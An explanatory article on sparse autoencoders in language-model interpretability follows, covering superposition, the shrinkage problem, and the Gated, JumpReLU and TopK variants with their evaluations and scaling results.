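# Sparse Autoencoder Variants in Interpretability: Cumulative Progress or Refinement of an Untested Idea?

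## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it assume?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by analyzing its internal computation. The method became popular for language models in 2023, and over the next two years researchers published modified versions, including Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. All of them keep the basic design of the 2023 original and its assumptions about how networks store information.

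### Activations, neurons and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, called its activation or activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, that list has 512 entries. SAE researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream or from inside an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The residual stream is the vector passed from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output to it. An MLP block is a bank of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

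Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons come close, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron, in a small language model trained for the study, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream has a more basic problem, because its individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

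So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is French". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. They were more definite about the form of features, which they expected to be directions in activation space. The classic evidence is that in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

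### Three features in a plane

If features are directions, a layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 features at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions.

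Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training tiny networks on invented data. Each input is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to squeeze it into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. When the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best layout is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 for 120 degrees. So when only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three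 readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5 readings are interference. Here they are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers the strengths of all three features from two numbers without error.

The trick has a limit, which shows up as soon as features appear together.

| Features present (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
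| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and none is recovered. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present half the time, the share is 57%. This is why sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs, is central to the idea.

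The same picture explains polysemantic neurons. If the horizontal and vertical coordinates are the activations of two neurons, the horizontal one is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, while the vertical one is 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Both neurons respond to more than one feature, and three features can't each have their own neuron when there are only two.

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition disappears without the ReLU. A purely linear network with m hidden dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Representing more features requires the nonlinearity to remove more interference. Five features in a plane form a pentagon, where neighbours sit 72 degrees apart and interfere by +0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. The trained network learned a negative bias that subtracts this interference, and lengthened its vectors to compensate. Elhage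 and colleagues thought superposition was likely to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the tidy geometry. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a more recent study of the model, restates the constraint that up to m represented features can stay at right angles, while a larger number must overlap.

### The original ReLU autoencoder

In the toy model the experimenter chose the features. In a real language model nobody knows what they are, and the task runs backwards: given a large pile of activations, find the directions. The SAE's starting point is that each activation x has the form

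x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are feature directions, m is now the number of features and is much larger than the number of dimensions, and the strengths a are never negative and mostly zero. An SAE tries to learn this decomposition with two layers. The encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers z, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

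z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the SAE's width. Many papers also call latents "features", but the two terms should stay separate because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is in dispute.

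Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of z multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Because no latent is negative, the L1 norm is the sum of the latents. Training could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every latent and lengthening the decoder columns to match. Researchers prevent this by either fixing the length of the columns or multiplying each latent by its column's length inside the penalty.

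The triangle shows why such a loss might pick out the right directions. An SAE with four latents that point right, left, up and down can rebuild any point in the plane perfectly. But when only the second feature is present, it needs "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, for an L1 norm of 1.37. An SAE whose latents point along the triangle's three feature directions needs only one latent at 1, for an L1 norm of 1. Both SAEs have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty favors the one whose latents match the features.

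In practice the two terms pull against each other. Every additional active latent gives the decoder another direction to work with, so reconstruction improves as more of them switch on, and the penalty grows. With λ at zero, nothing discourages a dense code that uses hundreds of latents for every token. With λ very large, the lowest loss comes from switching everything off and outputting the same vector each time. Anywhere in between, a latent stays on only where it removes more error than it adds in penalty, so weak features tend to vanish from the reconstruction. (The penalty also pushes down the latents that do stay on, a fault called shrinkage that the first variants set out to fix.)

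Three numbers describe where an SAE sits on this trade-off. L0 is the average number of latents active for each token, and lower means sparser. It is what researchers usually care about, but it is a count and moves in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly, and the L1 norm stands in for it. Explained variance measures fidelity:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

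An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The last number is how much the language model's next-token prediction loss increases when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. This number and explained variance can rank SAEs differently, because a small error in a direction that later layers depend on may do more damage than a large error in a direction they don't use.

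Because L0 and fidelity trade off, a high explained variance means little without the L0 at which it was measured. A fair comparison of two SAEs is either between their reconstructions at the same L0 or between their full curves of fidelity against L0.

### From sparse coding to Claude 3 Sonnet

The idea behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In their 1997 paper *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set*, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the visual cortex represents images with a few active elements out of a large stock. "Overcomplete" means the stock has more elements than the data has dimensions. Mathematicians in the field of compressed sensing have worked out conditions under which one can recover a sparse vector from a projection into fewer dimensions.

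Elhage and colleagues made the connection to interpretability explicit in 2022. They saw three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, find the overcomplete set of directions after training, or combine the two. They were cautious about the second approach because nobody would know in advance how many features to look for, and a large model would require factoring a matrix with something like millions of columns and billions of rows.

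Two papers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, built on an interim report by Lee Sharkey and others and worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their autoencoder used one matrix for both encoder and decoder. They had a language model write a description of each latent, then predict from the description where the latent would be active. On this measure, latents scored well above neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last. Dictionaries with a heavier sparsity penalty reconstructed the activations less accurately.

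Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to build networks without superposition but gave up. They chose SAEs over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because SAEs scale to large datasets, and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find structure that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as a layer of the model.

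Their most careful example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second copy of the model, started from a different random seed, had a latent whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91. No single neuron did anything similar. This is good evidence that some latents track something real, although the researchers said they had picked their showcase latents for being easy to analyse. They had looked for a satisfactory numerical measure of whether an SAE was working and found none, so they relied on manual inspection, reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and tests on toy models. They took no position on whether networks are really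 made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether earlier SAE results would hold in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent was active on both written mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes the training loss as a proxy for the actual goal,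 which was to find interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. A proxy metric is a score that researchers use in place of the thing they want, and nearly every score in this field is one because the true features are unknown.

### Three assumptions

The case for SAEs leans on three separate claims. Any of them could fail while the others held, and different observations bear on each.

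The most basic claim is that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. On this view, a feature's strength corresponds to a distance along a fixed direction, features combine by addition, and few are present at once. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are directions, from a strong one, in which all of them are. An SAE that is meant to account for a whole activation needs something near the strong version. A property that the network demonstrably uses but that no single direction captures would count against the claim. Examples would be a property whose values lie around a ring, or one that changes meaning with the length of the vector. Evidence that much of what the network computes with is present on nearly every token would also count against it, by contradicting the sparsity.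 Elhage and colleagues themselves pointed out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A test therefore has to fix the features beforehand, because redefining them after seeing the result could rescue the claim from almost any evidence.

Superposition proper is the claim that there are more features than dimensions, and that this is why neurons mix unrelated features. It would count against this claim if the number of distinct features in a layer levelled off at or below the number of dimensions. A dictionary of perpendicular directions would then be enough, and an overcomplete one would be splitting things that belong together. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, because they can arise in other ways. Features that sit at right angles to each other but at an angle to the neurons would make every neuron polysemantic with no superposition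 at all. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition among their open questions.

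The third claim, which is more about the method than the network, is that training for sparsity and reconstruction finds the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call this a fundamental premise of SAEs. But the loss doesn't measure whether latents match features, so training can lower it by learning latents that don't. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each at strength 1. Using one latent for each feature gives an L1 norm of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with an L1 norm of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single latent has a lower loss, so training will tend to merge the two features.

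Only experiments can show how often anything like this happens in real activations, and this claim is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers can generate artificial activations from a known list of directions, train an SAE on them, and measure how close the nearest latent is to each true direction. If the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the directions poorly, that would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learned different dictionaries, since they can't both have found *the* features, or if a dictionary of random directions scored about as well as a trained one on the tests researchers use to show that training worked.

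## How do Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders fix shrunken activations?

A case with one latent is enough to show why the L1 penalty shrinks the latents that stay on. Suppose a feature is present at strength a, and the SAE already has a latent whose decoder column has length 1 and points in exactly the right direction. If the latent takes the value z, the reconstruction misses by a − z, so

loss = (a − z)² + λz

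The slope of this loss with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which reaches zero at

z = a − λ/2

With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8. A value of 1 would reconstruct the feature perfectly, but the penalty would make the loss 0.4. At 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, so the total loss is lower, at 0.36. Shrinkage reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.3, and anything at 0.2 or below becomes 0.

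Statisticians already knew the effect from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a 1996 regression method with an L1 penalty. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived it for SAEs and then tested for it by training an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of Pythia-70M's six layers. In five of the six, the reconstructions were on average 11% to 16% shorter than the original activations.

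A short reconstruction is only weak evidence of shrinkage, because an SAE that misses part of an activation tends to produce short vectors even when its latents have the right sizes. Wright and Sharkey's attempted repair provides better evidence. They gave each latent an adjustable scale, froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active on the same tokens, and retrained the scales and the decoder without the sparsity penalty. The squared error fell by 9%. The damage to the language model's predictions fell by 24%, measured by how much perplexity rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Adjusting little more than the scales reduced the two measures by 6% and 16%.

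Shrinkage was real, but correcting it after training left most of the error in place. The one-latent formula doesn't include how often a feature is active, yet latents that were active more often needed more scaling up (the correlation with log frequency was 0.79). This mismatch may be partly because the formula ignores overlap between latents.

### The Gated SAE

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) set out to remove the shrinkage bias during training. They started from the fact that an SAE's encoder both detects which latents should be active and estimates how large each one should be. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but the penalty only adds error to the size estimates.

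A toy example in the paper shows that a ReLU ties the two jobs together even without a penalty. When a feature is absent, overlap with other features makes the encoder's reading noisy, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When the feature is present, the reading is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that cuts off at 0 gives the right strengths when the feature is present, but also turns the latent on half the time when it is absent. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces these false alarms to 16%, but a ReLU outputs only the amount above its cut-off, so a reading of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the differences between readings, turning 1.5 and 2.5 into 1 and 3. It would be better to cut off at 1 and leave readings above it unchanged.

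A Gated SAE can do this because it computes two numbers for each latent:

u_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

u_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

The latent is ReLU(u_mag) if u_gate is above zero, and 0 otherwise. This means u_gate only determines whether the latent can be active, and u_mag only sets its size.

The two paths share their encoder directions, because two separate encoder matrices would make the whole SAE 50% larger. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, written eʳ. Each latent therefore needs only two extra parameters, r and a second bias. SAEs with two independent matrices were slightly less accurate.

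Training is harder than the equations suggest. The natural loss would add a penalty for each open gate, but a gate is a step function, so like L0 it gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The team used this loss instead:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(u_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of u_gate. On its own, this penalty would tend to push the gates shut, because the reconstruction error can't send a gradient back through the step function to the gate's bias. The last term is an auxiliary loss that counteracts this by training the gate values to give a decent reconstruction on their own. Here x̂_frozen is what the decoder would output if ReLU(u_gate) were the latents. The decoder in this term is a frozen copy, so the auxiliary loss can't change the dictionary.

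A commenter on the LessWrong post about Gated SAEs pointed out that the penalty and the auxiliary term together are nearly the original 2023 loss. The gate is in effect an ordinary ReLU SAE, and its values shrink like any other's. This does little harm, because all that the output takes from u_gate is whether it is positive. The scale r, the bias b_mag and the real decoder receive gradients only from the first term, so they are free to learn the right sizes. (The penalty isn't completely out of the picture, since it still influences the directions that the two paths share.)

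The auxiliary loss requires running the decoder twice, so each training step takes up to 50% more compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baselines 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. They tested SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions at the same L0 at every Pythia-2.8B site, and at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma-7B.

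The main fidelity score was "loss recovered". It is 100% if the language model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0% if it does as badly as with a vector of zeros. These are three SAEs from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in prediction loss | Size of reconstructions (1 = unbiased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
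| ReLU, 196,608 latents | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gated, 131,072 latents | 28.5 | 98.58% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Gated, 131,072 latents | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.49 | 1.00 |

At roughly the same L0, the Gated SAE damages the model's predictions half as much, and for the same damage it needs fewer than half as many active latents. The gap looks tiny in the loss-recovered column because zeroing the residual stream raises the prediction loss from 2.5 to 19.6, so almost any reconstruction scores above 90% at this layer. The last column shows that the Gated SAE removes the shrinkage.

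Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement. The team took a trained ReLU SAE for the one-layer model, froze its directions, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This corrected the shrunken activations but closed only a little of the gap to the Gated SAE. They concluded that gating helps mainly by letting the SAE learn better encoder and decoder directions.

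An appendix to the same paper weakens the case that Gated autoencoders learn better decoder directions. To compare the dictionaries alone, the team replaced the encoders with a stronger search algorithm for choosing the active latents. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best ReLU dictionary was comparable to the best Gated one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from an encoder that selects latents more accurately from a dictionary of about the same quality. This is a smaller advance than the table suggests for someone who wants the dictionary to be a list of the network's features.

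### JumpReLU and the missing gradient

Gated SAEs are still a common baseline, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), but the Google DeepMind team itself moved on within three months. With shared weights, a Gated SAE is a roundabout way of giving each latent a threshold, which a single encoder with a different activation function could also do. The gate opens when u_gate is above 0. Multiplying u_gate by eʳ and swapping its bias for u_mag's gives u_mag, so this is the same as u_mag being above b_mag − eʳb_gate. The latent therefore equals u_mag above that threshold and 0 below it.

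Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, built that simpler SAE and trained its thresholds directly. With u = W_enc x + b_enc, each latent is

z = u if u > θ, otherwise 0

This function is called JumpReLU, and every latent learns its own positive θ. The loss drops the L1 norm and penalizes the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

In the one-latent case, the penalty for an active latent is now λ whatever its size, so its best value is a. Switching it off adds a² to the reconstruction error. The latent should therefore stay on when a² is larger than λ, which for λ = 0.4 means a strength above 0.63.

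| True strength | Best value with L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | Best value with L0 penalty, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Weak features still disappear under the L0 penalty, but strong ones keep their full size.

The threshold θ is difficult to learn. Suppose it is 0.5 and the latent's u on some token is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The same is true for almost every other token, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero and training would never change the threshold.

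The loss averaged over all possible tokens behaves differently. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 silences the latent on the few tokens where u falls between those values. On those tokens the reconstruction gets worse and the penalty gets smaller. The average loss therefore changes smoothly with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

slope = (average of I over tokens with u = θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

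Here I = 2θ d·(x − x̂), where d is the latent's decoder column. It measures how much the reconstruction error increases when a latent at the threshold is set to zero, and λ is the resulting reduction in the sparsity penalty. The last factor, p(θ), is the density of u at the threshold, which reflects how common borderline tokens are.

A batch of real data will contain hardly any tokens where u is exactly θ, so the training procedure uses tokens that come close. This is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a density from a sample. The kernel is a function that gives weight to nearby points, and its width ε, called the bandwidth, determines what counts as nearby. With the simplest kernel, a rectangle, every token within ε/2 of the threshold counts equally and the rest count for nothing:

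estimated slope = (1 / Nε) × sum of (I − λ) over the nearby tokens

where N is the number of tokens in the batch. Take 1,000 tokens, a bandwidth of 0.1 and 20 tokens near the threshold. If I averages 0.3 on those tokens and λ is 0.4, the estimate is 20/100 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.02. A negative slope means that the loss falls as the threshold rises. Gradient descent raises it, and the latent goes silent on tokens where it was contributing less than it cost.

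The program uses the real step function to compute the SAE's output, but when it computes gradients, it replaces the step's derivative with a rectangle of width ε around the threshold. It does the same for the jump in the JumpReLU. This kind of substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that their version, averaged over a batch, gives exactly the kernel estimate above. Other kernel shapes worked about equally well.

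The bandwidth, ε, matters more. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which later used the method on a much larger scale, too large an ε biases the estimate and makes the SAE sparse but less accurate than it could be. If ε is too small, so few tokens count that the estimate is mostly noise, the thresholds fail to train and the SAE isn't sparse. *Gemma Scope* uses 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

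In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the L0 penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train purely on reconstruction error, using whichever latents the thresholds leave on. The penalty therefore shapes the dictionary indirectly, whereas the sparsity penalty in the original SAE also acted on the encoder's weights.

For the main comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents each on Gemma 2 9B. TopK SAEs, a rival design from OpenAI, keep a fixed number of the largest latents for every token. The activations came from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, and each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and they were at least as good as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. They also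 took less compute to train than either, because they need no auxiliary loss and no sorting of latents. The team called them a "mild improvement", which seems right.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these very frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, which at this width allows for up to 78 latents. If there were 78, they would account for at least 7 or 8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspected that penalizing such latents might push the JumpReLU curve back towards the Gated one. If so, part of JumpReLU's mild gain in fidelity comes from these very frequent latents.

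### Were the new latents easier to interpret?

Both Google DeepMind papers treated higher fidelity at a given L0 as success. They also tested interpretability, but mainly to check that it hadn't suffered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe this in *SAEBench* as the usual pattern for new SAE designs, and say the interpretability results are often secondary or inconclusive.

In the Gated study, raters read examples of text on which a latent was active and marked the latent as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. They rated 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. With the answers scored 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than latents from the original SAEs (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that Gated latents were at least comparable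 to the original ones.

The JumpReLU study used a similar design. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 135 ratings for each of the three SAE types. The three types got similar scores, but a sample this size is only enough to reveal a big difference, not one of a few percentage points.

The automated test was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. It used the explain-then-predict method of Cunningham and colleagues, with Google's Gemini Flash as the language model. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. JumpReLU latents scored slightly better than Gated ones on average, but scores varied far more within each type than between them. The test was lenient, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation (with the values hidden). Latents from an SAE with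 random, untrained weights scored much worse than those from trained SAEs, though still clearly above zero.

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly reported similar results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They confirmed that Gated and TopK SAEs reconstruct much better than the original design at the same L0. But when they blindly scored 100 latents on how consistent and how complex their activity was, they found no discernible difference between the types of SAE. They also cautioned against reading too much into the reconstruction results, because a method that corrects shrinkage could reduce the error a lot without changing the dictionary.

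Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had replaced the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, which levels off for large values and so shrinks activations less. This improved both proxy metrics, L0 and reconstruction, but the latents became harder to interpret, and the team abandoned the idea. After the TopK and Gated experiments, Cunningham and Conerly wondered whether that judgement had been too harsh. Like the newer designs, the tanh SAEs had produced many latents that activated very frequently, but in the newer designs these seemed to be a problem mainly at high L0.

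The new designs plausibly help interpretability anyway. If a Gated SAE needs 12 active latents to match the fidelity a ReLU SAE reaches with 28, then anyone trying to explain what the model is doing on a given token has 16 fewer latents to interpret, though each may be no clearer than before. This helps only if the latents mean something, and none of these experiments tested that by checking latents against known features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well their interpretability measures tracked usefulness in practice.

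### Gemma Scope

JumpReLU became widely used largely because Google DeepMind gave away so many SAEs built with it. Its Gemma Scope collection, released in August 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, although many of the latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 SAEs. Widths range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents.

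To build Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Few academic groups could have paid for this, and cost was the main reason for the release. The team chose JumpReLU because it had slightly better fidelity at a given L0 and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. They also acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality, so researchers who downloaded Gemma Scope were using a design chosen largely on a proxy metric.

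Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but changed the loss. In the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that grows with the squared distance from a target L0, so that they could choose the sparsity in advance. They also added a penalty on latents that are active very often. JumpReLU makes the frequency penalty straightforward, because the straight-through estimator that supplies a gradient for L0 also supplies one for how often each latent is active.

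## How do TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders set the number of active latents?

Researchers who train a ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU SAE usually choose the penalty λ and then see what L0 they get. If they want about 50 active latents per token, they may have to train several SAEs with different penalties and keep the closest one. In June 2024, a month before JumpReLU SAEs appeared, a team at OpenAI took a more direct route. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and fixed the number of active latents in advance. Their TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

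z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The TopK design comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. With K = 2, latents of (5, 4, 3, 1) become (5, 4, 0, 0). No term in the loss penalizes the size of the latents that remain, so there should be no shrinkage. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the choice of active latents and searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, the best values were larger on average than the encoder's. TopK SAEs showed no such bias. The corrected ReLU SAEs still reconstructed less well than the TopK SAEs, which fits the earlier finding that shrinkage explains only part of the ReLU design's disadvantage.

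At the same L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs and about as well as Gated SAEs. The gap between TopK and ReLU SAEs grew with width.

### Dead latents

Gradient descent only adjusts latents that take part in the reconstruction, so a latent that never ranks among the K largest stays below the cut-off and is called dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. ReLU SAEs have the same problem. In Anthropic's largest, 65% of latents were dead. Dead latents waste compute and make the reconstruction worse.

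Two changes prevented most of these deaths. One was to start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. The other was an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents on whatever the live ones miss. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the live latents, the SAE takes the dead latents with the largest values (typically 512 of them) and uses them to build an estimate ê of that error:

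loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

The second term sends a gradient to the dead latents and turns them towards directions that the SAE doesn't yet cover. Once a latent points in a useful direction, its activation starts to rank among the K largest, and the latent is no longer dead. This term adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. In the team's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

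### Scaling laws

With K fixed and few dead latents, Gao and colleagues could compare SAEs of very different widths. They found that the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations followed a smooth formula:

L = A·n^(−α) + B

Here n is the width and L is the fraction of variance the SAE leaves unexplained. A, α and B depend on K. For K = 32, the published constants give roughly L = 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20, so doubling the width cuts the first term by 11% and leaves the 0.20 unchanged.

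| Width | Variance missed, K = 32 | Variance missed, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The team had not expected a floor, because a wide enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. Their best guess was that part of each activation has little or no structure for an SAE to learn. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, α was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small activations of the same dimension. The error from such a component would fall so slowly that it would look much like a floor.

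These constants describe one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of the formula without the floor to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent varied from layer to layer, and a layer's depth predicted it less well than the geometry of the layer's activations, including how many dimensions they vary along locally and how curved they are.

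Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that an SAE's loss can keep falling smoothly as the SAE gets wider, even if it isn't finding more of the network's features. They trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single feature with a continuous range of values. Extra latents, up to dozens of them, kept lowering the loss by covering the circle in narrower and narrower arcs. In a simulation that combined one feature whose loss fell slowly in this way with many simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the rest of its latents on the slowly improving one. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre of the circle, extra latents stopped helping early on.

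### How much the GPT-4 autoencoder missed

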